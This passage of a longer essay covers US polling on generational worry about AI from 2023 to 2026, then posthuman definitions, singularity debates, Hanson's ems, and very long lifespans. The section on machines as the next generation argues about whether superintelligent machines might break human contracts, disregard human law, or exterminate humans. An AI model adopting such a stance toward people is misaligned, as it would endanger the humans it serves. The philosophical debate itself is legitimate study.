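| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 points |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 points |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 points |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 points |

Until 2024 the figures fitted the prediction. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by 2023 worry had risen in every age group, most of all among people over 50. In the 2024 survey, worry increased steadily with age, so a researcher who had only that survey might have concluded that aging causes worry.

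Over the next two years, AI improved even faster and the gap nearly closed. Worry among people aged 65 and over was the same in 2026 as in 2024. It fell by nine points among those aged 50 to 64, who are now the least worried group, and rose by sixteen points among those under 30. The remaining four-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups could be due to chance in a sample of 3,488 people, and Pew treats them as about equally concerned.

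The rise among the young can't be an effect of aging, because the youngest group is no older on average than it was in 2021. New members can't plausibly explain it either. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young for the 2021 survey, and they make up about five-twelfths of the group. If the others had stayed at 31 percent, about 89 percent of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the group up to 55 percent. Many young adults must have changed their minds within five years.

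Events since 2021 are the most likely cause, but they affected age groups differently. A defender of the prediction could say that older people turned against AI first. If so, younger people followed within three years, and the generations no longer differ in how much they worry about AI.

Another poll shows the same shift among young adults. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which 47 percent of people aged 18 to 29 said that AI does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. The rise since 2025 was the largest in any age group. Among all adults, 39 percent gave this answer, almost the same as the 40 percent in 2023.

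### Why the young became more worried

Jobs are an obvious reason. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 63 percent of those aged 65 and over. The share among adults under 30 was 61 percent in 2024. Gallup, which asked about the next ten years, found a similar rise among young adults, from 62 percent in 2025 to 75 percent in 2026.

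Age affects what people stand to lose from a change as well as how easily they adapt to it. A 25-year-old may have forty years of work ahead, while most people over 65 have retired, so a new technology that threatens careers can worry the young more than the old. A change that threatened pensions might worry the old more.

Young people also worry about AI's effect on learning. In February and March 2026, Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 31 percent said AI made them angry, up nine points from a year earlier, while the share who felt excited fell fourteen points to 22 percent. Only 46 percent thought AI would help them learn faster, down from 53 percent. Among the adults in the survey, 83 percent thought AI designed mainly to finish tasks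 quickly was likely to make learning harder.

Young people's daily and weekly use of AI rose slightly over the year, and even the heaviest users became less excited and more angry, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the change. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, has a working theory that it comes largely from students who have paid for a degree and now see AI transforming the industry they had planned to enter. The survey included nobody over 29, so it can't show whether young people are angrier than their parents or grandparents.

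Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that young people drove a rise in concern about AI's effects on education and the environment.

All of these AI polls are American. Many of the reasons young people give concern college and first jobs, which differ between countries, so the gap may not have closed elsewhere. The European Social Surveys that Cutler and his coauthors used cover more countries, but they measured social attitudes and ended in 2012, well before the public had chatbots.

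### Slow to adopt, but not hostile

Age still makes a large difference to who uses AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February.

| Percentage who | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots in 2024 | 55 | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Use chatbots in 2026 | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use them daily in 2026 | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
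| Expect AI to harm society | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Are not sure how it will affect society | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |

The first two rows show older people taking up chatbots later than younger people. In 2026, people aged 50 to 64 used chatbots about as much as those aged 30 to 49 had in 2024, and people aged 65 and over had nearly reached the 2024 level of those aged 50 to 64. By this measure, each of these groups was about two years behind the next younger one. The lag is approximate because Pew changed the wording of the question between 2024 and 2026. The figures also can't show whether the oldest group will keep catching up or level off well below the others.

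Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but also the most likely to expect AI to harm society over the next twenty years. They are also the most likely to expect harm to themselves, at 37 percent, compared with 28 percent of people aged 65 and over. Older people would therefore seem more opposed to AI than younger people in a poll that measured only use, but less opposed in one that covered only its long-term effects.

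None of these questions asks whether people would undo AI if they could, so the answers can't identify reactionaries. The closest question is whether AI is advancing too quickly. Age made almost no difference there, with between 61 and 65 percent of every age group saying it is. But people can want a change to go more slowly without wanting to reverse it.

The young people in Gallup's study seem resigned to AI even when they are angry about it. About half expected to need it in further education, and nearly as many at work. The oldest adults in Pew's survey stood out most for their uncertainty. Among those aged 65 and over, 29 percent said they were not sure how AI would affect them personally over the next twenty years, compared with 12 percent of adults under 30.

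## What is a posthuman civilisation, and would it still have generations?

The old and young people in these surveys are all human, and a few decades separate them. Most writers expect a posthuman civilization after the singularity, whose members no longer have human limits. Writers disagree about which limits matter, so one may call someone posthuman whom another would call an unusually healthy human.

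### Who counts as posthuman?

Vinge's posthuman era begins when humans no longer set the course of events. He wrote that a machine like Good's would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Minds of roughly human ability might survive as working parts of larger ones. Some would only process signals. Others would be humanlike, but so devoted to a single task that people today would put them in a mental hospital.

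Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100, but he used the word "human" broadly enough to include even that.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) looked at individuals rather than at who is in charge. He defined a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology. He meant the capacities to stay healthy and active, to think, and to enjoy life and respond well to other people. Greene (2025), in *Posthuman*, describes this definition as widely accepted.

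Bostrom imagines someone who at first concentrates better and remembers names more easily. At 170, this person talks with friends in a descendant of English that can express thoughts unaided humans couldn't have, and listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above "bad Muzak". For Bostrom, one capacity far beyond the human range is enough to make someone posthuman, so a 170-year-old with the health of a 30-year-old and an ordinary mind would also count.

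Bostrom used a different test for whole societies. In his *The Future of Humanity*, a society has reached a posthuman condition if at least one of these is true:

- it has more than a trillion people;
- life expectancy is over 500 years;
- a large share of people have mental abilities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum;
- most people control nearly everything they see, hear and feel, most of the time;
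- psychological suffering has become rare;
- something else has changed as profoundly as this.

He admitted that the list is vague and arbitrary. It also doesn't require human nature to change. A trillion ordinary people in space settlements, about 120 times today's population, would be a posthuman society even though none of them were posthuman. Stopping aging would meet the second condition, because people who always kept a 20-year-old's risk of death would live about a thousand years on average.

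In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the philosopher David Roden defines posthumans by their independence from human systems rather than by a list of abilities. People rely on things outside their own heads for much of what they can do. For example, they need a number system that others invented to do long division. Cities and financial markets, in turn, need people to function. Roden calls this network of people, tools, languages and institutions the Wide Human. It includes anything that both depends on the network and contributes to it, such as domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes. A posthuman is something that came out of this network and that technical change has made able to function and reproduce without it. Its descendants are posthuman too.

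Roden wrote that AI in 2013 was not posthuman because people had to build it, maintain it and supply its power, as they still do. By his definition, an AI could outthink every human and still not be posthuman if it depended on people in these ways.

The three definitions disagree even about simple cases.

| Is it posthuman? | Vinge | Bostrom | Roden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy 200-year-old in a society like today's | No | Yes | No |
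| A superintelligent AI that directs all research but needs people to run its power stations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short-lived robots, no smarter than rats, that mine metal and build copies of themselves without help | No | No | Yes |

Scholars of literature and culture also use "posthuman" in a sense that does not require new kinds of beings. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) describes critical posthumanism as an attempt to stop treating humans as the center of everything while still holding them responsible for what they do.

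### Could humans understand them?

A common comparison holds that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, so trying to understand them would be hopeless. The programmer Hal Finney challenged this comparison on the Extropians' mailing list in 1998. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so a fair comparison should use what they do have, a built-in model of the world. A butterfly's model leads it to find flowers and avoid large animals. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so the model is right about humans at its level of detail. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have models good enough for living off people. Finney concluded that humans might predict some simple things about posthumans, perhaps by reasoning from natural selection, even if most posthuman thought remained beyond human understanding.

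All of Finney's examples are insects that survived. The Rocky Mountain locust once swarmed across the western United States in the trillions, but the last known living specimens date from 1902. Settlers had probably destroyed it by plowing the valleys where it laid its eggs, and a locust's model of the world did not include plows. Humans are better off because they can reason about things that have never happened. They can be fairly sure, for example, that posthumans would need energy and could not send messages faster than light. But humans could get a few such predictions right and still miss the fact that decides whether they survive.

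Roden is less hopeful than Finney about prediction but more hopeful about understanding. He thinks a break with the Wide Human would be like a process whose outcome people can discover only by letting it run. Once it had happened, they could study it and predict similar cases. He also sees no reason to think that posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle. That would require a limit on human understanding fixed by a human essence, and he doesn't believe humans have an essence. The technology that created posthumans might also produce go-betweens able to think in both human and posthuman ways.

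Roden accepts that unaltered humans might be unable in practice to understand posthuman thought. Someone who can't follow a posthuman's reasoning is no better off for knowing that her inability isn't a necessary limit on humans.

Roden argues that people ought to judge the beings their technology may produce, but can't do so in advance. He concludes that they have an interest in creating posthumans, or becoming posthuman themselves, so that somebody can make the judgment. Yet he also cites Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for conscious minds to keep up, and whole inhabited planets end up as raw material. Curiosity about posthumans is a poor reason to create them if doing so might leave nobody to judge the result. Roden objects to the strictest form of caution because banning every technology with uncertain effects would rule out almost any decision,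 including the decision to give a technology up, but his objection still allows a ban on the most dangerous projects.

Roden, in *Posthuman Life*, also criticizes both supporters and opponents of human enhancement for imagining posthumans as better or worse versions of themselves. Bostrom's imagined 170th birthday party is open to this criticism because its guests enjoy music, games, conversation and charity work, things a professor might also enjoy.

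Mike Lorrey, another participant in the 1998 discussion, thought that people would see further as they became more intelligent, so the singularity would always lie ahead of them, like a horizon. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone who became more than human, but he thought the word "horizon" wrongly suggested that the same person would complete the journey. He compared the change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. Calling the child an enhanced embryo would hardly describe what had happened.

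### Does acceleration lead there?

A civilisation can change rapidly and still be human. If AI brought a century of medical progress in ten years, as Dario Amodei predicts, people would be much healthier, but they could otherwise stay the same and remain in charge.

New kinds of mind could also appear without much acceleration. In 1998 Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman minds of a sort already existed, since companies use language, writing, money and law to build Boeing 747s, which no one person fully understands. If people later linked their brains directly, he wrote, individuals might merge into a shared mind while an economist noticed only "a modest increase in GNP". Roden likewise thinks that posthumans could separate from humanity gradually over many lifetimes, as new species do.

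Bostrom argues that a posthuman future becomes more likely over time, even if progress is slow. If the chance of reaching it stays at one in a thousand each year, and humanity doesn't die out first, the probability is 63 percent within a thousand years and more than 99 percent within five thousand.

The calculation fails if the yearly chance falls toward zero, so Bostrom considers what could keep civilization at a human level forever. The laws of physics don't seem to forbid posthumans. Great difficulty would only delay them, as long as people can divide the work into manageable steps. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and every secret laboratory permanently. Enforcing it might take constant surveillance or technology that changes what people want, and a society that used such methods might already count as posthuman. Bostrom accepts that a very stable government with these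 powers could prevent further change.

The futurist John Smart has proposed that accelerating technological change eventually causes civilizations to disappear from view. According to his transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, advancing civilizations learn to do more computing with less space, time, energy and matter. They therefore build ever smaller and denser structures instead of spreading among the stars, and eventually live in conditions resembling a black hole. Smart thinks this happens to all civilizations, which would explain why astronomers have found none. He expected each civilization's stray radio signals to stop after its singularity, so astronomers could test the idea if they found several civilizations at different stages.

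The main objection to Smart's explanation is that it allows no exceptions. At 1 percent of the speed of light, a single group that preferred to expand could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Smart answers that turning inward is a regular stage of development, like the stages an embryo goes through. But biologists know those stages because they have observed many embryos, whereas we have observed only one civilization, and it has not turned inward. A civilization that did turn inward might also find it hard to disappear completely. Chalmers expects even an "inward" explosion of intelligence to affect the outside world, and the civilization's computers would give off heat.

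### Machines as the next generation

Any posthumans that arrive soon will share the world with people already alive. Chalmers worried that superintelligent machines might compete with humans or wipe them out, and might not care what humans value. Robin Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, replied that older generations have always had such worries about younger ones. The old grow weaker, later generations are more capable, and customs and loyalties drift from one generation to the next. Most people who lived a few centuries ago would dislike much of what their descendants believe.

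In a second reply, to the AI researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Hanson connected this conflict to acceleration. The LessWrong post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces the reply. He wrote that human values have changed faster when human powers grew faster. If change speeds up while lifespans stay the same or increase, each person lives through more of it. Old people then share the world with younger generations who are more powerful and whose values the old dislike. Hanson thought it made little difference whether those generations were machines or "biological meat", which extends the argument for a widening generation gap beyond the human species.

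His solution is also old. Workers save while they are strong so that they can live on their savings when they are weak, and in rich countries the young mostly honor the arrangement. Hanson wanted the law to strictly enforce such contracts, along with bequests that pay later generations to keep up old loyalties. Machines that took over after contract law was deeply established would hesitate to break it for fear of undermining their own agreements. *Chalmers Reply #2* quotes Hanson's earlier advice that people and machines should keep the peace with each other through the same institutions they use among themselves. He distrusted building machines with approved values instead, because somebody would have to control every team that might build them differently.

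Chalmers answered that the difference in power between machines and humans would be far greater than between young and old people. Humans might have too little to offer the machines, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He pointed to what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Whether the machines kept their contracts would depend on their values, so the problem Hanson wanted to avoid would return. Readers of the LessWrong post added that human generations may disagree about religion or whom to fight, but children seldom have both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents.

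Chalmers has the stronger argument here. Pensions are secure partly because young workers expect to grow old, so a worker who supports cheating retirees damages a system she will need herself. A machine that never expects to decline doesn't have this reason to protect the weak.

### Copied minds that grow old

Hanson, however, believes that some machine minds would age. His book *The Age of Em* is about ems, or emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. In an interview with MIT IDE, he says that a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, and that most ems would be copies of the few hundred best human workers. An em could work for perhaps a century of its own time before it had to retire to a slower speed.

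He expects this because he thinks minds, like computer programs, lose flexibility as changes pile up in them. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) stated the same idea as a law that every software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. Studying living people can't confirm this for minds, because anyone with eighty years of experience also has an eighty-year-old brain. An em would have the experience without the worn-out cells, so it would allow the first test of the effect of experience alone.

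If Hanson is right, generations would pass very quickly. At a thousand times human speed, a century takes about five weeks, so an em that retired to human speed in January would see ten century-long careers pass, one after another, by the following January. Retirement would be cheap because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. The money that runs an em for one day at full speed would run it for a thousand days at human speed. That is longer than the em era, which Hanson thinks might last only a year or two, though the em would experience no more life than in one day at full speed.

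Ems could also save copies of themselves every few minutes of subjective time. If a worker became rigid, an employer could replace them with a copy saved when they were 40, and the older and younger generations would be the same person at two ages. In the 1998 discussion, Lorrey had imagined a similar generation gap, based on the version number of a person's software instead of their age.

If ems' minds aged, Hanson would have a partial answer to Chalmers, because ems would need secure retirements too. But this answer applies only to machines that resemble people. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), objects that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are as human as we are and gives only about 2 percent of his pages to biological people. If ems felt nothing, nobody would owe them a retirement, and the owners of an outdated em could switch it off.

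### Would people who live for centuries block change?

Medicine might extend life without making anyone more intelligent. With a life expectancy of 500 years and a stable population, only about 6 percent of people would be under 30, compared with roughly half of people today. If opinions changed only when the young replaced the old, they would hardly change.

But adults sometimes change their minds, and a long life gives them more time to do it. At the rate of lasting change that Kiley and Vaisey found on one abortion question, the average person would change their mind on it twice in 500 years. A society of very old people could therefore keep changing its views, unless the rate falls with age.

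Bostrom thinks health might determine whether people who live very long keep growing. If Beethoven and Goethe were still alive, they might have become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about the achievements of their youth. But if they had stayed healthy and vigorous, they might have kept growing, as people and as artists, to a maturity nobody can now imagine. Bostrom says only that this can't be ruled out. Vinge made a similar point in his 2007 talk.

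Healthy people may also keep their jobs. If people held senior positions for four hundred years instead of forty, about 0.25 percent of those positions would open each year instead of 2.5 percent. The findings of Azoulay and his coauthors suggest that a leading scientist who stayed active for centuries could discourage newcomers throughout, even while still having excellent ideas. Rotating official posts would not limit such a scientist's reputation.

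It is hard to tell how many people want such long lives. In a survey Bostrom cites, only 27 percent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Yet 64 percent of the same people said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol.

Vinge thought that no mind could live forever without growing. After a few thousand years at the same capacity, he wrote, it would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind that did grow might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Bostrom is less worried, because an education can transform people without ending their lives. He thinks people can gain a great deal and remain themselves if they keep their memories and feelings. That is convincing for any one step, but a thousand years of such steps could make a person differ more from her younger self than she now differs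 from her grandchildren. Vinge also expected posthuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make it impossible to say how old any of them was.
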